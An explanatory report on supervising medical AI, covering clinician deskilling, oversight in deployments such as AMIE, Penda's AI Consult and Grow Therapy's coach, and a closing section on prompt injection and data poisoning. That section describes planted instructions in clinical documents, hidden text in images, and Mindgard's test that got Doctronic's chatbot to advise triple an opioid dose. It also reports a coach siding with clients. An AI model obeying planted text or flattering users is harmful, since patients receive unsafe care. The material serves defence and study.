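In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so this share, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of quality.

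Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

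| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed, but there were too few for a reliable comparison.

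### Other explanations for the fall

The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors to the periods before and after AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors may have found less simply because they were busier or more tired. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for differences between the patients.

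Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study by Budzyń and colleagues did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that some centres' detection rates before AI were high partly by luck, since the centres with the highest rates had the largest falls.

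The examinations that used AI give a further reason for doubt. A combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have kept the rate at or above the original 28.4 percent. The rate was 25.3 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload that affected everyone could explain this pattern, as could doctors becoming less attentive whether the software was on or off.

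Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In an eye-tracking experiment cited in the study, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was marking growths for them, which gives this explanation some support. Changed habits would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but the difference wouldn't help a patient examined on a day without AI.

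### Later studies

The study closest to a replication found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

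| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 percent disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase.

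The two studies can both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' unaided performance only while they are still using it. This would not reassure patients much, because most hospitals that adopt such software intend to keep it.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, is more like the Polish one in this respect. Detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which would randomly assign when each doctor works with AI. Until someone runs one, deskilling among experienced doctors remains a plausible risk, supported by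 one study but not found in two others.

### If reviewers lose skill

Deskilling would matter most where a safeguard relies on a clinician noticing the AI's errors. When the software fails to mark a growth, the doctor has to see it without help. Budzyń and colleagues measured this ability on days without AI. If it declined, doctors would miss more of the growths that the software also misses.

In the earlier model of physician review, the physician caught 40 percent of the AI's errors. If that share fell by a fifth, as unaided detection did in Poland, she would catch 32 percent. With an AI that errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, she would catch 16 errors instead of 20. Her review would then reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 8.6 percent of cases, up from 7 percent. This calculation is an illustration, since finding growths in a bowel and reviewing software's advice are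 different tasks. In the mammography experiment on automation bias, less experienced radiologists were much more easily misled.

As reviewers lose skill, they disagree with the software less often, so its record of agreement with clinicians improves even though it has not become more accurate. A hospital might therefore not notice the loss of skill, and a regulator who relied on that record might allow less review.

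Any loss of skill would be most obvious when the software stopped working. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that doctors used to AI might do worse than they originally did if a cyberattack suddenly made it unavailable. Hospitals could guard against this by keeping some sessions without AI and tracking what each doctor finds in them. The Polish centres made such tracking possible by alternating days with and without AI. If the software prevents cancers, patients in the sessions without it might miss that benefit.

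Emanuel and his co-authors, by contrast, count deskilling as an argument for letting AI work alone. That argument may one day apply to reading mammograms, but it is weaker for colonoscopy, where the software only marks growths that the camera shows, and a doctor still has to steer the camera to them and remove them.

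## Supervised AI in working clinics

Screening software answers one question about an image, but a chatbot that interviews patients can leave out an important question, misread an answer or cause needless alarm. A supervisor has to follow the conversation to notice these mistakes. A practice in Boston, a chain of clinics in Nairobi and an American therapy company have used language models with real patients, each dividing the work between software and clinicians differently.

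### AMIE in a Boston practice

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM-based system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment exchanged typed messages with AMIE on their own computers up to five days before the visit.

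AMIE asked the patient what was wrong, then chose further questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the information it lacked. It summarised the answers and invited corrections. At the end, it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. The clinician who then saw the patient received a transcript and a summary.

A physician watched each conversation live, over a video call in which the patient shared the screen. She did not approve AMIE's messages before the patient read them, so this was human-on-the-loop oversight, though of an unusually intensive kind. She had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

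- she had an immediate concern that someone might come to harm, such as a patient at risk of self-harm;
- the exchange with the AI caused the patient significant distress;
- she saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient had written;
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but commented on three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. By the calculation used for Utah's staged reviews, 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3 percent.

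The interviews also produced information the practice lacked. Two other patients had to leave the study partway through because they wanted to discuss something different from the complaint in their chart. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the study excluded both.

### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians read the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and determined the most reasonable final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90 percent). Its first choice was right in 55 (56 percent).

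Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no access to medical records and could not examine anyone, which may be why it suggested broader investigations.

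The clinicians could read AMIE's transcript before the visit, so the study did not compare AI with clinicians working independently. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the transcript. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement with no confirming test. A clinician who had read AMIE's list of diagnoses may have been more likely to choose one from it, which would raise AMIE's score. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, though slightly lower than in the others.

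The study provides little evidence about the most dangerous situations because staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. AMIE therefore never had to recognise an emergency, a task on which ChatGPT Health did badly in the Mount Sinai test. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and knew that a physician was watching. The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointment without using AMIE, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

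Brodeur and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which conversations most need a supervisor. AMIE's stated confidence rose as a conversation went on, but higher confidence was not associated with better accuracy, so a practice could not safely use it to decide which patients' conversations to leave unsupervised.

### A plan that only the physician sees

In a simulated study that Brodeur and colleagues describe, an earlier version of AMIE gave patients no medical advice. It took the history, ended the conversation and sent its diagnoses and treatment plan only to an overseeing physician. Its histories and plans were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians doing the same job.

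This arrangement puts the physician in the loop because she can change a bad plan before the patient hears it. She doesn't need to watch the conversation live and could review several cases in one sitting. In Boston, by contrast, patients read AMIE's suggested diagnoses as soon as it produced them, so a supervisor had to be present.

However, as with Utah's renewals, a physician who reviews afterwards cannot see what the software failed to ask. She must think of the question herself and contact the patient, whereas the Boston supervisor who asked about emergency symptoms could get an answer immediately. The physician also receives AMIE's conclusion along with the facts, which makes automation bias more likely.

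### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians see the patients and make the decisions, and an LLM checks their work for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice and treat the full range of acute and chronic illness.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, called AI Consult. When a clinician finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician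 can still keep the original decision. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda had to work out when the software should interrupt clinicians. The first version ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. There was also a risk that clinicians would learn to ignore red alerts if they saw too many, so Penda made the software more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, even though many of those alerts were reasonable.

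The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. About half the clinicians had AI Consult, and independent physicians judged the records.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half, so the software had many errors to find.

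Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the software prompts clinicians to add what they have left out of their notes and the reviewers could judge only what was written. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first draft set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. Their skills may have improved rather than eroded, or they may have learned what to type to avoid the alert. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

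### Did Penda's patients do better?

In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 percent of visits with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it, according to the medical news outlet ReachMD. Ranji cites this Kenyan trial in arguing against replacing physicians.

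Michigan Public (2026) instead reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, such as deaths or unresolved symptoms, that was not statistically significant. Both reports could be accurate if the 23 percent figure was adjusted for differences between the groups. Either way, the trial was too small to settle the question. At those rates, only about 200 patients had a treatment failure, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people.

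The benefit to clinicians' work was clearer. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit to health might justify using it if its bad advice rarely does harm.

That condition is less secure than Penda's own checks suggested. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024, apparently of visits that used AI Consult's first version. The reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8 percent). Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all visits, so they often disregarded the software, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations still reached the final record.

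Clinicians therefore kept about 42 percent of the harmful advice out of the record, close to the 40 percent assumed in the earlier model of physician review. The notes are unusually direct evidence of what advice busy clinicians let through, though they do not prove that patients received the recommended treatment.

Penda's quality team had checked 100 cases from the first version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8 percent, a random sample of that size would almost certainly have contained some. Either the software behaved differently in the later period or the outside reviewers were stricter.

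### Monitoring 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it in about ten months. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring clinicians to approve every message would slow the service, and that they would still miss serious problems because people watching for rare events struggle to concentrate for more than 30 minutes. Grow Therapy instead uses three layers of protection.

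1. **Design.** Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it not to diagnose, recommend drugs or handle a crisis. The company tests each new version on simulated clients, including one who asks about anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.
2. **Live monitoring.** A separate LLM reads every message for signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.
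3. **Later review.** Another LLM scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians read the safety events first, then a selection weighted towards low-scoring and unusually long conversations, plus a random sample of the rest.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. The scores therefore help reviewers find poor conversations, but a ratio of four can still leave most of them unflagged. Suppose the software flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 20 percent of the flagged ones are poor, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Then 20 poor conversations are flagged and 45 are not, so the software catches only 31 percent of them. At the same ratio, it would have to flag 20 percent of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones.

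Human reviewers found two faults that the automated layers had not corrected. The live monitor was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach also tended to side with clients in their quarrels with others, and adopted their view more as conversations grew longer, so the company reduced how much earlier conversation the model could draw on. In both cases a clinician had to notice a pattern across many conversations, which someone approving messages one at a time might have missed.

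Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked, but give no figures. They also do not report how many safety alerts the system raised or how many crises it missed. The number of missed crises matters most for a service whose clients may be suicidal. To estimate it, clinicians would have to read a large random sample of conversations that raised no alert. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy. A fourth, Ethan Goh, who led the trials of GPT-4 with physicians, advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. Their account of how the system works is valuable, but they have a stake in the product they are assessing.

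The argument that there are too many conversations to review is also weaker than the total suggests. More than half of the company's roughly 25,000 therapists have at least one client who uses the coach. If the conversations were spread evenly among those therapists, each would have had about 28 to read in ten months, or about three a month. The therapists already have access to the transcripts, and they know the client. Reading the transcripts later would not replace live monitoring in an emergency, but it could help therapists notice if the coach was working against the treatment.

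### What an AI does with a correction

A supervisor who notices an AI's error still has to correct it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI decisions, compared different ways of telling an AI that it had made a mistake. The audit used 300 past cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese hospital, 96 to an American one, and 108 teaching cases.

The researchers replayed each case in stages. At each stage, an AI system was given only the results available by then and had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient could go home. The replay could not respond to those choices, so if the AI ordered a test the real doctors had never performed, no result came back.

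Many systems made dangerous decisions before reaching the right diagnosis. Of the Chinese cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2 percent included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system tested, gave an acceptable final diagnosis 91.6 percent of the time, but 35.2 percent of those cases included such a decision. The most common fault was omitting something urgent, which a supervisor who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed.

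To test oversight, the researchers went back to the first error in a case and had the same AI continue from there, with different feedback each time.

| Feedback | Error resolved at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

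The percentages come from 150 errors. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated each continuation for the harm that could follow if someone acted on the decision, since no patient was affected. They used only the evidence available at that point and did not know what feedback the AI had received. The middle rating counted unless the three differed widely, in which case a senior physician decided.

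Rejecting the AI's decision without explanation was hardly better than saying nothing. An explained correction resolved about three times as many errors, but new problems also became more common, and only 39.6 percent of the corrected cases had a safe outcome over the next two decisions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI sometimes kept following the correction after new results had made it outdated.

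The differences between the kinds of feedback are more reliable than the percentages. An LLM had identified the errors, and the clinical reviewers confirmed only 84 of the 150. Among those 84, explained corrections had a slightly larger advantage over bare rejections. Clinicians also disagree about harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions in a pilot, they agreed only a little better than chance on which could cause moderate or severe harm. A language model also wrote the corrections, and the reviewers considered 72.0 percent of them clinically valid. A careful physician might write better ones, but she would first have to notice the error, and the audit did not test whether physicians would.

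The result also applies only where the AI tries again after a rejection. In the audit, the software that had made the mistake tried again without being told what was wrong. A physician in Utah who refuses a renewal stops that prescription, and her veto protects the patient because she can then talk to the patient and decide for herself.

### Time, information and power to act

Each arrangement makes different demands on the person responsible for catching errors.

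| Arrangement | Time | Information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | A physician for the whole of every conversation | The conversation as it happens | Stop it, or speak to the patient |
| AMIE in simulation | A review of every case | The history and AMIE's proposed plan | Change the plan before the patient hears it |
| AI Consult at Penda | Moments during the visit to read an alert | The patient, the record and the software's objection | Make the final decision |
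| Grow Therapy's coach | Alerts and selected transcripts | Transcripts, scores and the therapist's knowledge of the client | Restore or withdraw access, and have the system changed |

The Boston arrangement used more physician time than ordinary care because one physician watched the conversation and a clinician still saw the patient. That is reasonable in a first test, but a practice short of doctors could not sustain it for long. Penda's design needs the least extra time, and the clinician who must resolve a disagreement with the software is with the patient and can ask another question or repeat an examination. But it needs a clinician for every visit, so it can improve existing care more easily than extend care to people who have none.

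Grow Therapy's clinicians have considerable control over the system but little over a conversation while it is happening. If a client becomes suicidal at three in the morning, monitoring software has to recognise the danger and pause the AI coach, and the therapist may not see the alert until later. The client's safety depends on the software's sensitivity, which the company has not published.

Supervising an AI that makes a series of decisions will take more time than clicking approve or reject. For the AI to continue with the case, the supervisor has to write out the right action and the reason for it, then look again when the next test results arrive.

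## Manipulation of medical language models

The mistakes supervisors found in Boston, Nairobi and Grow Therapy's coaching were accidental, but an attacker can also cause mistakes by tampering with the text an LLM uses. In prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model while it is in use and makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false material in the data a model learns from or retrieves facts from.

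### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

Ordinary software mostly keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. If a patient types a command into the "allergies" box of a form, the program stores the words without acting on them. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the patient's messages and any documents it has looked up as one stream of text, and must infer from the wording which parts to follow. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that LLMs have no inherent way to separate safe data from instructions.

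In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injection, which a user types into the conversation, from indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, an imported clinical note or another outside document. For example, a clinic's software might read a letter from another hospital before drafting a patient's lisinopril renewal. If someone has planted instructions in that letter, the software may recommend a higher dose, even though neither the patient nor the clinic has done anything unusual.

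The passage can work by giving an order or by making a false statement that sounds like a colleague's opinion. The false statement is harder to detect because medical records are full of such opinions. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested existing defences on a system of cooperating LLMs. The best defence stopped the attacks that gave the system orders, but a false note attributed to a team of specialists still changed the answer in 31 percent of cases with one underlying model and 44 percent with another.

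Someone with a stolen password logs in as another user, and the hospital can lock them out by changing the password. An attacker can use prompt injection without logging in, by planting text in a document that the software is meant to process. The software then acts on that text with its own legitimate permissions. Deleting the document ends that attack, but another document can exploit the same weakness.

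### The test of Doctronic's chatbot

In January 2026, Mindgard tried to manipulate the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal pilot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported in March that the testers got the chatbot to repeat false vaccine claims and triple the usual dose of an opioid painkiller. Most of the changes lasted only one conversation. However, the unsafe dose could also enter the briefing note the chatbot writes for a physician, who might then approve it, according to SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*.

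The test produced unsafe text, not medication. Neither Axios nor MedCity News reports that the testers requested or received a prescription.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, replied that text in a chat cannot authorise a prescription and that the test had not changed the chatbot for anyone else. He told Axios that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as opioids, and that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions in its national service. He said the Utah service has further safeguards. It cannot start a drug or change a dose, it checks doses against outside databases, and a separate AI layer monitors the conversations for risky behaviour.

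Mindgard did not test the Utah service, and Garraghan said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. If Pavelle's description is accurate, the opioid result could not have led to a prescription in Utah. His reply is less convincing about the national service. The main safeguard there is a physician's review, and the physician may be reading the note that the attack has altered.

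Doctronic and Mindgard, which sells security testing, both have a commercial interest. Mindgard says it reported the flaws twice in January and that Doctronic's support team closed the ticket both times while the flaws could still be exploited. Pavelle told MedCity News that he doubted there was "a large black market for statins". That is a fair point about patients who might cheat to get drugs for themselves, but someone who wanted to harm a patient would have a different motive.

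### Experiments on medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often prompt injection works. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks a chatbot for treatment, and ran each three times on three inexpensive models. In 108 of the 216 conversations, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's message. The added text was meant to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment, from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

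The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4 percent), compared with 4 of the 108 conversations without manipulation. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave it in all 36 of their manipulated conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. In 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

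The degree of danger to the patient made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. The article reports that 33 of 36 attacks succeeded in the "extremely high" harm scenarios and 42 of 45 in the "high" harm ones. Its list of scenarios suggests that these two results are swapped, but both rates are above 90 percent.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three of the strongest models of October 2025. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fifteen attempts are too few for a precise rate, and the companies have since released newer models, but the result suggests that more capable models are not automatically safer.

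These experiments show how readily a model follows planted text, not how easily an attacker can plant it. In the test of the stronger models, the attacker controlled software in the patient's browser and could probably have changed the chatbot's replies on the screen directly, even if the model resisted every manipulation. A planted document is a greater concern for clinics because it requires no access to anyone's computer.

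For *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built 9,697 test items, including 644 with an attack in the user's question and 582 with an attack in a retrieved document. They graded the answers of 13 models from 0 to 4 by the harm a patient could suffer. A larger share of the failures were of moderate severity when the attack was in a document than when it was in the question. Defences that reduced the number of harmful answers did not always reduce the number of severe ones, so a clinic that only counts successful attacks could choose the wrong defence. In the document attacks, the software has already retrieved the planted document, so the test does not measure how often that would happen.

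Sakib and colleagues tested whether a second opinion from another LLM protects against manipulation, using systems in which several LLMs play specialists and discuss a case. They used 591 questions from the US medical licensing examination and eight kinds of attack, and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | With the new defence |
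|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen team, MedAgents design | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen team, MDAgents design | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| One Llama model | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama team, MDAgents design | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Using teams helped a little in two cases and made results worse in the third. All members of a team read the same planted text, so they tended to make the same mistake, and voting then could not correct it.

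The new defence separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from other people's judgements about them. A model then checks each judgement against the findings alone and removes unsupported ones, and the system decides again. This works well because the models could usually recognise the planted text as unsupported. When Sakib and colleagues asked models that had followed the text to check it separately, they rejected it in 84 to 89 percent of cases.

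The defence hardly changed accuracy on cases without an attack. It was less effective in a harder test, in which the models wrote their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list. Harmful answers in that test fell from 27–33 percent to 12–20 percent. The defence also relies on the clinical findings being genuine. The attackers in the study could add a false opinion to the record but could not change a laboratory result, and the defence would have accepted a changed result as evidence.

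### Hidden text in medical images

Some models read images as well as text, and an attacker can place words inside an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images of 18 confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. They made 594 attacks on four models, trying each time to make the model overlook the cancer. In some attacks, the planted words were so faint or small that a person would probably not notice them.

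| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so no clinic should have used them alone. Clusmann and colleagues also asked a second copy of each model to look for tampering, but this failed to protect three of the four. Instructions to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but did not protect the other models.

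All 18 cancers looked highly suspicious to the eye, so a radiologist who opened the image would have had a good chance of seeing the cancer despite the hidden words. A radiologist who read only the model's description would have had no reason to check the image.

Newer models have the same weakness when interpreting video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of operations, with questions such as whether there was bleeding or a surgical sponge in view. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80 percent of questions correctly without an attack and 45 percent when the attack added misleading text to the question. The other three fell to between 21 and 26 percent.

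Words planted in the surgical video could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Less conspicuous words, made to look like an ordinary on-screen display, usually had a smaller effect. A surgeon would probably see the bleeding herself. She would be less protected against a wrong sponge count, because the software would be there to catch a sponge the team had forgotten.

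### Poisoned training data

In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, an attack that takes place before anyone uses the model. AHRQ PSNet summarises the paper in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments a model learns from), or 0.001 percent of the text, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent, according to a passage of their paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate, and an attacker would only have to put them online and wait for a developer to collect them.

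The effect was modest, though the tiny share of altered text and the low cost are alarming. If 4.8 percent is a relative increase, a model that had given 100 harmful answers in 1,000 would now give about 105. The increase is still concerning because it would affect every user of the model, and a clinic would have no planted document to find.

Standard tests did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work. Many such tests use exam questions with fixed answers. A model can answer those correctly and still give harmful answers to open questions about the poisoned subject. A hospital that chose its software by exam score would therefore not notice the poisoning. Goh, Liu and colleagues recommend harder tests of clinical reasoning, which are more likely to reveal corrupted knowledge, and documentation of where the training data came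 from.

The researchers also proposed a filter that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. In a simulation, the filter caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, missing about 8 in every 100 harmful items. That figure does not measure how many correct statements the filter would also flag. The filter can also check only general facts. For example, advice to continue lisinopril may contain no false statement about the drug and still be wrong for a woman whose kidneys are failing.

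For tools that look up documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often more pressing than poisoned training data. That seems right for most clinics. An injected document can affect a particular patient today, while an attacker who poisons training data must wait for a developer to use the data and cannot be sure what the model will learn.

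### Limits outside the model

None of these defences makes a model immune, so a clinic also has to limit what a manipulated model can do. Ordinary program code can enforce such limits because nothing in the conversation can change it. Suppose planted text makes the renewal software recommend four times the woman's usual dose of lisinopril. A rule in the code requiring the new dose to match the last prescribed dose would block the prescription.

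| Safeguard | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drug list and dose ceiling | A drug outside the list, or an excessive dose | An approved drug at its usual dose that the patient should no longer take |
| Independent pharmacy check | A dose or combination that conflicts with the pharmacy's own records | A harmful renewal that looks routine |
| Restricted permissions | Changes to the record, or orders sent without approval | Bad advice in a draft |
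| Logs of what the model read and did | Repetition of the attack, once someone has found it | The first cases |

A fixed list of drugs with a dose ceiling is the strongest protection against the most dramatic attacks, including the one on Doctronic's public chatbot. It protects much less against an attack that hides a reason to stop a drug. If planted text made the software ignore a new stomach ulcer, it could renew a blood thinner at the patient's usual dose without breaking any rule about drugs or doses.

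The pharmacy's check helps only if the pharmacist uses information other than the software's manipulated note. If she compares the prescription with her own dispensing records, she may find an interacting drug that the note omits.

Restricting permissions means giving the software access only to what its task requires. Goh, Liu and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts instructions for patients leaving hospital and prepares changes to their medication, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list. Restricting permissions also protects privacy, because an attacker cannot extract everyone's records from software that can open only one patient's. However, an assistant that cannot open last year's hospital letter may miss something important in it.

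Logs are most useful if they include the documents the model read as well as its conclusions. An investigator who finds a planted guideline could identify every other patient whose advice drew on it. If the clinic has kept only the conclusions, each affected case will look like an unrelated mistake.

### What a physician can see in a summary

Many proposals for medical AI, including that of Clusmann and colleagues, call for a person to check critical decisions. Whether that person could notice a manipulation depends on what they see. None of the attack experiments, including that of Lee, Jun and colleagues, tested review by a clinician. The closest evidence is the trial in Pakistan, in which planted errors lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI, even though they had the whole written case. A physician with only a summary would have less information for detecting such errors.

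In an example from Sakib and colleagues, a system correctly recommends a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. After someone plants a note that cites expert consensus, it recommends reassuring the parents instead. A paediatrician who had to approve that recommendation could catch the error.

- If the summary mentions the exposure and recommends reassurance, she should notice at once, because the advice conflicts with a fact she can see.
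- If the summary adds that specialists consider the drug unnecessary, she may hesitate but defer to them.
- If the summary leaves out the exposure, she sees a healthy baby and a sensible recommendation. No amount of care would reveal the problem.

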